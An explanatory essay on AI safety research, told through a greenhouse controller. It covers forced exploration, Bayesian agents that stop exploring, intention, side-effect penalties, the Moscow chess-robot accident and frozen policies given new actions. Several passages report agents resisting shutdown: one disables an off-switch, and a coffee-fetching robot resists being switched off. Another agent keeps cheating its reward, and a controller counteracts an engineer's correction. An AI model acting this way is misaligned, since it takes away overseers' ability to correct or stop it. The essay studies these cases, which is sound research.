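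In a comment on Cohen's forum post about the paper, *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Rohin Shah summarised the paper and said he expected such an agent to destroy itself eventually, because he thought destruction was unlikely to become physically impossible. It is much more plausible that a flood would become impossible, since a valve is easy to disconnect. But someone has to disconnect it before the flood, and the theorem does not give a date for the flood.

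### Whether the theorem reaches systems that people build

No program can meet the standard that the theorem assumes. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for deterministic programs by constructing an environment that runs the agent's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent always gets 0 when it could have got 1, so it fails even the weak standard. Cohen and colleagues add, in their paper on Inq, that no program of any kind can be strongly optimal in the full class. People do not meet the standard either. A co-author of the 2020 paper, for example, wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and never tested it.

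The objection is correct about the standard, but the same conclusion holds for an ordinary controller for a different reason. The 5% explorer picks each output with probability at least 0.01 in every minute, so whenever a situation recurs, it has a chance of at least 0.01^m of carrying out any given sequence of m actions. If the situation recurs forever, the explorer will carry out that sequence infinitely often with probability 1. This controller therefore also tries everything, and any event that stays accessible will happen. The argument does not use the No Heaven assumption, and it holds for a controller that is far from optimal.

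The theorem and this shortcut both require the system to keep some minimum chance of taking every action, so neither applies to a frozen policy that always takes its top-scoring output.

Most learning algorithms that provably keep regret low essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours, according to *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025). *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reports the same pattern and explains that nearly all of this work assumes an agent can recover from any error, so a bad experiment does only limited harm.

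Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call Heaven or Hell to show what happens without that assumption. One of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. If it tries either action, it risks permanent low reward, and if it ignores either, it risks missing the high reward. No algorithm can guarantee a good result in this problem without a further assumption or outside help.

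Low regret is also a more demanding goal than asymptotic optimality, because it compares the agent with the best policy from the start, not just from the state the agent has reached. Cohen and colleagues therefore regard their result as the more serious one, since even the weaker goal forces the agent to try everything. Many trained systems have neither guarantee, though, and for them the question is whether they still explore.

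A commenter on Cohen's post raised a different worry, that the class of all computable environments includes worlds where the laws of physics change tomorrow. Someone who knows they will not change can act optimally without such exhaustive exploration. Cohen agreed that one can be fairly sure about physics, but replied that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between forgoing knowledge and risking destruction.

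In the greenhouse, the commenter's point means that the controller can open the valve less often, but it must still open it. A controller that knew the valve's effect never varied would need to open it only once in the heat to learn that it cools the room, and would have no reason to keep checking. If each opening had a one in a thousand chance of flooding the cupboard, that single test would probably do no harm. The controller would still learn how to use the valve, which is all the view requires.

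### How long everything takes

A guarantee about infinite time doesn't limit how long learning takes. With random exploration, the expected wait grows exponentially with the length of the sequence the learner has to find. The 5% controller opens the valve at random for about one minute in every 100, so it would take around 10^20 minutes to happen to keep it open for ten minutes in a row, which is far longer than the age of the universe. If the valve had to prime a pump for ten minutes before it cooled the room, with no reward on the way, the controller would in practice never learn that the valve cools the room.

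This is the most serious objection for anyone who wants to use the theorem as a forecast, and it has only a partial answer. When each step brings some reward, the controller does not have to find the whole sequence by luck. On a hot afternoon, one minute of water already helps, so the controller learns to open the valve for one minute, and then for twelve in a row because each minute helps.

When a sequence of actions is rewarded only at the end, an agent's chance of completing it depends on how the agent explores. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length, but it decides afresh at each step whether to continue. At each step it gives a ten-step expedition a chance of at most 1/1,100, so exploring this way completes one no faster than random exploration does. An agent that uses Thompson sampling instead draws one possible environment at random, according to its current beliefs,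 and acts as if that environment were real for a period of time, with later periods lasting longer. If it draws an environment in which ten minutes of priming starts the pump, that single draw is enough for it to carry out the whole sequence.

Cohen and colleagues also ran approximate versions of such agents for a limited time on a ten-by-ten grid with walls, traps, and dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell held a trap with probability 0.2, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 at every later step. Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent all explored until they fell into traps. They earned less reward than Mentee, an agent that leaves its exploring to a mentor who knows where the traps are.

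With that many traps, somebody who entered ten new cells at random would avoid every trap only about 11% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the danger is not always remote, but it doesn't show how likely it is in a typical workplace. Unlike the greenhouse controller, the agents knew from the start that a cell might contain a trap, but they explored anyway.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

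A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for each environment it might be in, updates these probabilities as it observes, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects to gain more reward from the information than it loses by exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which it stops exploring.

The agent in the example has two actions, and each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from then on, or 0 forever. In a greenhouse, this second action might be opening a valve that works only once the water company has turned on the supply. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the rewards never starting and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to their starting at step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1, and less for each later step.

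Never exploring is worth 0.5. Trying the valve once at step 0 is worth

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

The agent has a 1/4 chance of finding a reward of 1 that lasts forever. Otherwise, it loses one step's reward and returns to the safe action. The best policy therefore explores early.

Now suppose the agent tries the valve at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises from 1/2 to 102/103. Another try at any later step is then worth at most

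(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 from the safe action. The agent never tries again, even if the water company turns on the supply at step 101. A further try pays only if its chance of success is above 1/11, and by the same arithmetic any failure from step 8 onwards leaves the chance below that for good.

This agent learns and maximises expected reward without error, but it can go forever without finding out what its actuator does. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every learner will find out.

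The same thing happens to AIXI, the best-known ideal agent, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses cover all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that it was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not. Lattimore and Hutter describe the key step as showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring, so the Try Everything Lemma does not apply to it. Cohen and colleagues call this behaviour reasonable given their own theorem, since an agent that decides further exploration is not worth the risk may survive.

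In the comments on Cohen's post, Wei Dai asked why the paper did not recommend Bayesian optimality instead of asymptotic optimality. Cohen answered that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some choice of starting probabilities, so knowing only that an agent is Bayes-optimal is little help in predicting how much it will explore. He thought a Bayes-optimal agent trades off learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but does not necessarily strike the right balance.

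Whether the greenhouse agent learns what a new valve does also depends on its starting probabilities. If it assigns an untried valve a fair chance of helping and expects little harm from a test, it opens the valve at once, as in the first step of the example. If it expects only a small benefit or sees a risk of lasting loss, it leaves the valve alone. It may also give up after a few badly timed failures. The agent can therefore remain unaware of what the valve does, but an engineer would have to check case by case whether any of these reasons applies.

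Designers can also restore exploration. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that adding a component such as Thompson sampling helps with AIXI's failure to converge on optimal behaviour. Kim and Lee make Self-AIXI, a variant that predicts its own future actions, act at random at a small fixed rate, and prove that its value then comes close to the best possible. The greenhouse's engineer could make the same change to a Bayesian controller that had stopped trying the valve, perhaps only to improve its disappointing summer performance.

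## The view that ignorance does not prevent harm

An optimizer can do harm with an actuator without learning what the actuator does to its surroundings. If its world model does not predict a harmful effect, the optimizer cannot cause that effect on purpose, but it also cannot take care to avoid it, so it may still cause the harm by accident. People who take this view conclude that the safe course is to limit what a system can do, regardless of what it knows.

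Suppose the greenhouse controller has learned that the valve cools the room, and suppose that ten minutes of running water floods the electrical cupboard. The controller foresees the flood if its world model predicts it.

| | No valve | Valve connected |
|---|---|---|
| Controller foresees the flood | Dry, even if a flood would raise its score | Depends on its objective: it can flood the cupboard on purpose or shut the valve after nine minutes |
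| Controller does not foresee the flood | Dry | Flood on any afternoon when cooling takes ten minutes of water |

In both rows, the cupboard stays dry if there is no valve and no engineer rewires an existing output to the pipes. Adding the valve removes that guarantee.

The apparent counterexample, the planner that skips every action missing from its table, keeps the cupboard dry only until it gains an entry for cooling that leaves out flooding. Engineers usually connect an actuator for some purpose and make sure the system can use it for that purpose, so most extended systems probably have this kind of partial knowledge.

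A better objection is that the symmetry leaves out the controller's incentives. Because the reward ignores the cupboard, a controller that predicts the flood has no incentive to prevent it and may even have one to cause it. Suppose the cupboard also powers lamps that overheat the room every noon. The controller might then open the valve at dawn to flood the cupboard and put the lamps out. Predicting the flood protects the cupboard only if a flood would also lower the reward, so an optimizer with a narrow objective may be safer without that ability.

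### When a controller intends a flood

Two formal accounts of intention distinguish precisely between pursuing a flood and merely causing one. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends to affect an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. To intend a particular result, the agent must also have given that result a probability above zero and must expect no other result it considers possible to be better. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death.

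Ward, MacDermott and colleagues use a similar test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. They add conditions for agents with several reasons for acting, but the simple version is enough for the greenhouse case.

On a hot afternoon, with the room at 26 °C, opening the valve cools it to 25.5 °C after a minute, while "off" leaves it at 26 °C. If "off" were also guaranteed to bring the room to 25.5 °C, the controller would lose nothing by choosing it, so the controller intends the cooling. If "off" were instead guaranteed to flood the cupboard, as opening the valve does, the room would still be too hot, so the controller does not intend the flood, even if it foresees it. Ward and colleagues give the similar case of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance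 money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. They note that lawyers have a separate category, indirect intent, for side effects that a person was almost certain would happen.

The lamps change the result. If the lamps were going to fail at noon anyway, the controller would have no reason to open the valve at dawn, so it intends the flood as a way to cool the room.

On both accounts, an agent cannot intend an effect it does not foresee. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the agent to have given the outcome some probability. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent intends an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own causal model. If a controller's model shows the same dry cupboard whatever the controller does, none of its actions can count as an attempt to flood the cupboard. However, Ward and colleagues object that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition lets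 an agent intend results it cannot influence, so that a video app could "intend" that a viewer falls asleep with the app still running.

Ward and colleagues also propose testing for intention by fixing an outcome in advance and checking whether the system then behaves differently. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ran to the end of the level anyway, so it had not intended to get the coin. An engineer could similarly wet the cupboard by hand and see whether the controller still opens the valve.

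The test can mislead. GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The extra sentence more likely alerted the model to what the text was about, but a naive reading of the result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. A controller that passes the test still floods the cupboard, because the test concerns why it opens the valve, not how much water comes out.

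Ignorance does not settle who is to blame, either. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame by how much an action raised the probability of a bad outcome compared with an alternative, and reduce it if the alternative was costly. The probability can be the one a person should have believed, as with a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug. Suppose an engineer thinks that running the pipe past the cupboard has a 1% chance of causing a flood, but the figure in the valve's manual is 60%. A safe route would have cost 20 more, on a scale where an extra cost of 100 would excuse the choice completely. The engineer's degree of blame is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 by his own estimate and 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 by the manual's.

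### Side effects of a narrow objective

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the shortest path, the robot will probably knock it over. An objective that mentions only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no value to anything else, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a large disruption. A designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but there are too many other possible harms to list, such as shorting out an electrical socket.

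Amodei and colleagues class this problem as a fault in the objective that would remain even if the system had learned everything perfectly, and they treat harm from poor data or an inadequate model as a separate problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) makes the same distinction. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) counts both kinds of harm as side effects and argues that a system can produce them even when its users fully endorse its objective. Its example is self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The rule against hitting obstacles was sound, but the cars lacked the information that edging forward would startle the birds, and developers solved the problem by adding it.

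The greenhouse has both faults, and correcting only one doesn't help. If the engineer adds a penalty for floods, a controller that doesn't predict the flood will not factor in the penalty and will open the valve as before. A controller that predicts the flood but has no penalty for it will also leave the valve open. It will shut the valve after nine minutes only if it has both the penalty and the prediction. Disconnecting the valve prevents the flood without either correction, which is the strongest practical argument for limiting actions.

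### Why penalties for side effects depend on prediction

Researchers have tried penalising change in general so that they don't have to list every vase. The agent receives its task reward minus β × d. Here d is the distance from the current state to a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, and β is the weight of the penalty.

In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalize an agent by β times d, the average loss in its ability to reach other states. Suppose the greenhouse planner's model has 42 states: 21 temperatures, from 10 to 30 °C, each with the cupboard either sound or ruined. The heater and valve can produce any temperature, but nothing can repair a ruined cupboard. The planner can reach all 42 states before a flood and only 21 after it, so the penalty is 21/42 × β, or 0.5β. A large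 enough β will outweigh any gain from a cool afternoon. If the model leaves out the cupboard, it has only 21 states, and the planner can still reach all of them after the flood, so the penalty is zero for every value of β.

In one of their experiments, the agent had to push a box out of its way to reach a goal, and taking the shortest route meant pushing the box into a corner, where it could not be moved again. Without a penalty, the agent took that route. With the reachability penalty, it took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. However, the agent estimated what it could reach from moves it had already made during 9,000 practice episodes. It could trap the box repeatedly in practice because every episode started afresh. A greenhouse controller that learned the same way would have to ruin a real cupboard before it learned that its actions could do so.

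Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces reachability with a set of auxiliary objectives. For an action a in state s, the penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could still collect under auxiliary objective i, and ∅ means doing nothing. The auxiliary objectives can be random. In the box test, five random ones were enough to stop the agent from trapping the box, although none described the harm. This counts against the claim in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) that an agent must understand the value of everything around it to avoid side effects. Turner's agents had no such understanding.

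These methods did need accurate predictions. Turner and colleagues drew their random objectives over the states of the environment, so if the states left out a cupboard, every objective would leave it out too. Saisubramanian and colleagues note more generally that such methods assume the agent's representation of the state is good enough to calculate the change.

The penalty also fails if the agent does not look far enough ahead. In another test, the agent would shut down unless it disabled an off-switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary objective gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, discounted by 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is then only 1, though the action prevents a shutdown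 that would lose 250. The agent without a world model disabled the switch. Planners with perfect models, which simulated doing nothing for several steps, did not.

Lindner and colleagues call the ability to predict consequences fundamental to minimising side effects, but point out that an agent with very detailed predictions will find that almost everything it does changes something. It then either does nothing or needs a penalty so small that it fails to prevent real harm. Doing nothing can also be unsafe, for example when driving on a motorway. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weight of the attainable utility penalty while the system is in use, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Such a limit is more suitable for a valve that sometimes wets the floor than for one that can ruin the cupboard the first time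 something goes wrong.

Amodei and colleagues also consider penalising an agent for being in a position to do damage, whether or not it plans any. A cleaning robot would then keep its bucket of water out of a room full of electronics. The best-known measure of an agent's influence is empowerment, the maximum information that its actions can carry about the future state. They concede that empowerment is a poor measure of danger, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as one bit. In the greenhouse, a fifth output raises the maximum for one action from 2 bits to about 2.32, whether the valve releases a few drops or a whole reservoir.

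### The chess robot in Moscow

In July 2022 a chess-playing robot broke the finger of its seven-year-old opponent at the Moscow Chess Open. According to The Washington Times (2022), video shows the robotic arm removing a piece from the board and the boy quickly moving one of his own onto the same square. The arm reached for the new piece but gripped his finger, and it took about 15 seconds to free him. *Chess-playing robot breaks child's finger at Moscow event* (Associated Press, 2022) reports that four adults rushed in to help and that the robot had appeared at many earlier events without incident.

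These reports do not describe the robot's software, but a machine that could recognise a finger and was built to avoid hurting one would presumably have let go. Like AlphaGo, the robot was a narrow game-playing system, and nobody has suggested that it was trying to intimidate the boy. It gripped his finger as it would have gripped a piece on that square. By the definitions above, it could have intended to grip the piece, but it could not have intended to break the finger.

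One accident shows that this kind of harm happens, but not how often. The machine's earlier events passed without incident, which suggests that such accidents were rare for it. Saisubramanian and colleagues recount a similar case in South Korea, where a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor after mistaking it for dust.

92.9 NIN's *Chess-Playing Robot Breaks 7-Year-Old Boy’s Finger During Tournament* quotes the president of the Moscow Chess Federation as saying that the operators would have to think about "strengthening protection". The operators could teach the robot to recognise hands. They could also fit a gripper too weak to break a finger, which would work however badly the robot saw the board.

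### Whether accidents are smaller and easier to stop

Someone who relies on ignorance as a safeguard can accept all of this and still prefer accidents to planned harm. The boy whose finger was broken by a chess-playing robot finished the tournament in a cast, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022). Amodei and colleagues think that simple systems' mistakes can often be corrected without much harm, as when a badly designed advertising system loses revenue until somebody replaces it. But they expect that an agent that has found a way to cheat its reward won't be inclined to stop. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot sent to fetch coffee resists being switched off because staying on is a step towards getting the coffee. A greenhouse controller with no model of engineers would not resist them like this.

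An optimizer can cause accidental harm as reliably as planned harm when the harmful action is also the useful one. The claim that accidents are smaller seems to assume that an optimizer rarely stumbles on the worst thing it could do. That is true of random valve openings, which would almost never flood the cupboard. But a controller that has learned to use the valve needs twelve minutes of water when it starts from 26 °C, so it floods the cupboard every time. From 24 °C it needs eight minutes, and the cupboard stays dry.

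Such accidents can also persist. The flood does not lower the controller's score, so the controller repeats it every hot afternoon until a person notices. Saisubramanian and colleagues observe that side effects that don't interfere with the task are hard to spot at design time. The controller can also counteract an engineer without having a model of engineers. If the engineer half-closes the water main and the room cools half as fast, the controller keeps the valve open for 24 minutes instead of 12 and releases the same amount of water. Closing the main completely would stop the flooding, but it might not if the system had planned the flood and foreseen the engineer's response.

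Easy correction helps most when the damage can be undone. If drying out the cupboard costs £200 and the engineer notices after the third flood, the loss is £600. If the first flood destroys a £50,000 switchboard, noticing it at once does not recover that loss. Turner and colleagues describe design as a series of rounds in which people see a mistake, correct the objective and let the agent try again. Irreversible damage carries over into every later round. Amodei and colleagues cite industrial process control as a case where people may be unable to correct or oversee the harm.

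An engineer can therefore rely on accidents being small only by knowing the worst the actuator can do. Limiting actions can require similar knowledge. A timer that allows five minutes of water a day would keep the cupboard dry and still cool the room by 2.5 °C, but an engineer who did not know about the cupboard might have set it to fifteen minutes. Leaving the valve disconnected requires no knowledge of where the water goes, but the greenhouse then stays hot.

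## Whether frozen policies can use actions they were never trained on

Ignorance of a new actuator should limit a policy most when the policy is frozen, because its parameters cannot change in response. Researchers have tested this by training policies on one set of actions, freezing them, and then giving them a different set. How well a policy uses the new actions depends largely on how it chooses an action from its observations.

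### One output unit for each action

Most policies that choose from a short list of actions end in a fixed output layer. The earlier layers turn the observations into a vector of numbers h, and each action i has its own weights w_i and b_i. The score for action i is z_i = w_i · h + b_i, and the policy picks that action with probability

e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

This is why the greenhouse network kept opening the valve on cold nights after the engineer rewired its "high" output. Training had fitted that output's weights to cold readings, and the weights contain no representation of a heater.

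An added valve has no weights and no term in the sum, so the policy cannot choose it until someone adds a fifth output.

### Algorithm Distillation and the shuffled moves

A frozen policy might cope with changed actions if it could learn from observing their effects. In-context reinforcement learning tries to give policies this ability. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes such a policy as π_θ(a_t | s_t, C_t), where s_t is the current state and C_t is a record of past states, actions and rewards. C_t grows by one entry at every step, so the policy can improve even though its parameters θ stay fixed.

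Algorithm Distillation, a method from 2022, produces these policies by imitation. Researchers run an ordinary learning algorithm on many tasks and save its whole history, from early clumsy attempts to later competent ones. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. The transformer learns the pattern of improvement in these histories, so on an unfamiliar task it does better from one episode to the next with no change to its weights.

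*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this ability extends to new actions. The test environment, Darkroom, is a grid in which one hidden cell gives a reward of 1. The agent sees only its own coordinates, so it has to remember where it has already looked. Each action is a sequence of three steps, each of them up, down, left, right or stay, so there are 5^3 = 125 possible actions. Sinii and colleagues trained on 50 of these, chosen at random, and held back the other 75, along with some of the goal cells.

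With the 50 actions it was trained on, the Algorithm Distillation model found held-back goals about as well as its training goals. Its success rate fell when Sinii and colleagues shuffled those actions, so that an output that used to move the agent left might now move it up. It also fell when they replaced them with 50 unfamiliar sequences. The frozen model could not be used at all with 75 or 125 actions, so they had to give it a new output layer and train it again from scratch.

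The failure on shuffled actions is surprising, because the record contained the evidence the model needed. Whenever an output moved the agent the wrong way, the new coordinates showed it. Sinii and colleagues also tried shuffling the actions during training, which should have forced the model to use its record, but performance on shuffled actions got slightly worse. They concluded that the architecture itself has to make the order of the actions irrelevant.

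That conclusion rests on one small grid and one kind of network, which the same paper describes as sensitive to its training settings. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* (2026) reports a better recovery in a different setting. Its models predict how an action will edit a database, given a record of earlier actions and the edits that followed. The researchers kept the names of the actions but reassigned their effects. The models' F1 score, which combines the share of predicted edits that were right with the share of real edits the models predicted, rose from 0.378 with 16 recorded executions to 0.604 with 64. This shows that a record with enough entries can override what a model learned in training. But the models only predicted effects and did not choose actions, so the result doesn't show whether a policy with a fixed output layer would act on the correction.

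### Scoring an action by what it has been seen to do

The policy in *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning* (Jain, Szot and Lim, 2020) scores a description of each action, whereas a standard policy scores numbered positions in a fixed output layer.

They tested it mainly on CREATE, a set of two-dimensional physics puzzles inspired by the video game *The Incredible Machine*. The policy places tools on a screen, one at a time, to steer a ball to a goal. CREATE has 12 tasks and 2,111 tools, including ramps, trampolines, cannons, fans, conveyor belts and buckets.

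The descriptions come from recordings that researchers make before any puzzle starts. A script launches a test ball at each tool 1,024 times, varying its starting position, angle and speed, and logs seven points along each path. A cannon, for example, catches the ball and fires it in a fixed direction, so its paths look very different from a ramp's. A separate network then compresses all the paths for tool i into a code c_i of 128 numbers. It learns by reconstructing the paths from the code, without using rewards or information about the puzzles.

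The policy combines each code with its own encoding of the current screen, s, and computes a score f(c_i, s). It picks tool i with probability

e^(f(c_i, s)) / Σ_j e^(f(c_j, s)).

The formula resembles the one for a fixed output layer, but a single function f scores every tool, so the list can have any length and order. Another part of the network chooses where on the screen to put the tool. When somebody supplies new tools, the compressing network turns recordings of them into codes and the policy scores those codes, with no change to either network's weights.

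Jain and colleagues found that such a policy easily overfits to the tools it trains on. They therefore gave it a different random selection of tools in each training episode, rewarded it slightly for varying its choices, and kept the version that did best on separate validation tools. Without the random selections, the policy did better on its training tools and worse on new ones.

The same design in the greenhouse would let a policy use the valve immediately. Suppose the engineer has trained a policy on many heaters, vents and fans, and each code is a single number Δ, the change in temperature per minute. Suppose training has produced the scoring function f = −10 × |T + Δ − 20|, where T is the room temperature. At 26 °C, "off" scores −60, the three heater settings score −61, −62 and −64, and the valve, with Δ = −0.5, scores −55. The policy has a 99% chance of opening the valve in the first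 minute, compared with 1% in any given minute for the learner that explored at random 5% of the time.

The recordings that let the policy use the valve contain temperatures, so the code has no information about water flooding the cupboard. In CREATE, likewise, the recordings follow only the test ball. A policy of this kind receives only what its designers thought to record, which will usually be the effect they wanted from the actuator.

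Somebody also has to make the recordings, and Jain and colleagues list having the agent gather its own as future work. *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning* (2025) describes an agent that does this by exploring each new set of actions without reward. It represents each action by the change of state it causes. The agent keeps training, however, so it is not frozen.

### How far the skill stretches

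Jain and colleagues varied how much the new tools differed from the training tools, measured by tool angle, the distance between codes, and the proportion of unseen tools in the selection. Performance declined gradually on all three measures, and the policy never abruptly lost the ability to use new tools.

A harder test held out whole classes of tools. The policy trained with ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, then had to solve puzzles with triangles, levers, fans, conveyor belts and funnels. The gap between training and test performance grew, but Jain and colleagues still report reasonable success on three puzzles. In another of their environments, a policy that builds towers out of solid shapes did poorly on the equivalent test. They suggest that it had seen too few classes of shape. In the greenhouse, a policy trained only on heaters would face a similar jump if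 it were given an actuator with a negative Δ, since it never trained on one.

The failures in CREATE are partly due to wrong information about the actions. The network sometimes encoded the wrong direction for a conveyor belt, and the policy then relied on that code when it used the belt. Jain and colleagues say more recordings could improve the codes. A policy that has an actuator's direction wrong will still use it, as the greenhouse planner did when its table wrongly predicted that the valve would warm the room.

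Comparing the frozen policy with retrained ones shows how much the codes help. On the puzzle Push, a policy that started from scratch with the new tools needed around 3 million steps to match what the frozen policy achieved without any training on them. A standard policy that kept its earlier layers and got a new output layer needed over 1 million. When Jain and colleagues let their policy continue training on the new tools, it improved quickly.

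The zero in that comparison doesn't count the recorded launches, which total 51,200 for fifty new tools at 1,024 per tool. In *Zero-Shot Action Generalization with Limited Observations*, Alchihabi, Zhang and Guo (2025) repeated the experiment with only five, seven or nine recordings per tool and compared the original method with their own, AGLO. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the ball reached the goal.

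| Puzzle | Recordings per tool | Method of Jain and colleagues | AGLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | 3% | 23% |
| Push | 9 | 5% | 21% |
| Navigate | 5 | 2% | 13% |
| Navigate | 9 | 0% | 16% |
| Obstacle | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 9 | 0% | 8% |

With so few recordings, the original policy could accept new tools but could hardly use them. AGLO gets more information from each recording by comparing it with recordings of the same tool and of others. It also trains the policy on invented tools, whose codes blend those of two real tools. Without the invented tools, AGLO's success rate on Push with five recordings fell from 23% to 7%, so a policy's skill with unfamiliar tools depends on the variety of its training as well as on the information about those tools.

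Alchihabi and colleagues say the original work used 45 recordings per tool, but the appendix by Jain and colleagues gives 1,024. If the appendix is right, five recordings are only about 0.5% of the original number, which makes the collapse of the original method less surprising.

### Learning an action's effects by trying it

Sinii and colleagues proposed Headless-AD, a design that needs no recordings. It is Algorithm Distillation (AD) without the output layer, or "head".

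At every step of training, the method gives each available action a new random code. The codes are vectors of equal length at right angles to one another. Because they keep changing, the network cannot learn that a given code means "left" and can infer what an action does only from what happened after it in the record. The record shows past actions as codes and follows a list of the codes for all available actions.

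The network outputs a vector, which the method compares with the code of each available action. It then either takes the action with the most similar code or picks one at random, with more similar codes more likely. In use, the codes are drawn once and stay the same for the whole run. For a greenhouse with five control outputs, the network would begin with five meaningless codes and a thermometer. Once the record included one code followed by a cooler room, the network could output a vector close to that code on a hot afternoon.

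Sinii and colleagues first tested this on bandits, where each of several arms gives a reward with its own fixed probability. They trained a network on data from Thompson sampling on bandits with 4 to 20 arms, then froze it and ran it on bandits with up to 50 arms. The scores below are scaled so that random choice is 0 and Thompson sampling is 1.

| Arms in the test | Headless-AD | Without the list of available actions | With codes not at right angles |
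|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Headless-AD matched Thompson sampling at every number of arms tested, and equalled or beat versions of Algorithm Distillation retrained for each number. The list of actions matters more as the number of arms grows, probably because a network without it must infer where the available actions lie in the space of codes.

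An extra arm is only mildly novel, however, because it gives a reward with some probability, just as the others do. Darkroom is a harder test, and after training on 50 actions there, Headless-AD kept its performance on 75 new actions and on all 125 together. Its average success rate over all the action sets, including the shuffled one, was 0.87.

Many of the unseen actions in Darkroom had similar effects to familiar ones. Away from the walls, the 125 action sequences end on only 25 different cells, so with a random split, an unseen sequence almost always ends on the same cell as a familiar one. To check whether this overlap mattered, Sinii and colleagues trained on sequences that end 0, 1 or 3 cells away and tested on those that end 2 cells away. Performance dropped slightly but stayed well above chance and above ordinary Algorithm Distillation.

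The method limits the number of actions, because the 512-dimensional space used for Darkroom has room for only 512 codes at right angles to one another. The tests also kept the set of actions constant throughout each run, so they do not show how quickly the network would discount its record of the old actuator if an engineer rewired an output halfway through.

### Frozen weights that still explore

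Headless-AD learns what an action does by taking it, so it can behave similarly to the learner with the ε-greedy rule while its weights stay frozen. In Darkroom it tried an average of 57 different actions per run, out of an average of 70 available. Its designers had encouraged this by tuning the training settings to maximise the sum of the final reward and the fraction of available actions that the network tried.

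A policy can accept new actions and still ignore most of them. Sinii and colleagues trained one variant of their policy to reproduce the code of the next action exactly, whereas the normal version only has to make its output more similar to the right code than to the others. On bandits, the variant settled early on a mediocre arm and tried 2.4 arms on average, compared with 19 for the normal version. In a greenhouse with a new valve, the variant might never open it, but that protection would come from a training detail unrelated to safety.

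Sinii and colleagues warn that their model might carry out harmful actions before learning that they are inappropriate, and that it might need a while to understand an action very different from those it was trained on. The model can learn that an action is harmful only if the harm appears in its record. In the greenhouse, the record would show only successful cooling, however many afternoons it covered.

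### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In these experiments, a frozen policy could use a new action if its designers had built it to accept new actions and it received information about the action's effects. The ordinary Algorithm Distillation model had this information in its record but could not apply it to more than 50 actions. The policy of Jain and colleagues accepted any tool but made little use of one that came with only five recordings. Both designs are now several years old, and their tests were small by current standards, so larger systems may behave differently.

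Evidence still supports the need for information about a new action. *Relational Learning as World Modeling* gave models a fixed record of 16 executions and varied how many involved the action in question. The F1 score was 0.048 with no examples of the action, 0.403 with one and 0.700 with four. A suitable model can therefore learn a good deal about an actuator from a few uses. Shuffling the record so that each consequence appeared next to the wrong action removed the benefit, which means that the models were using the link between an action and its result and gained little from seeing more data alone.

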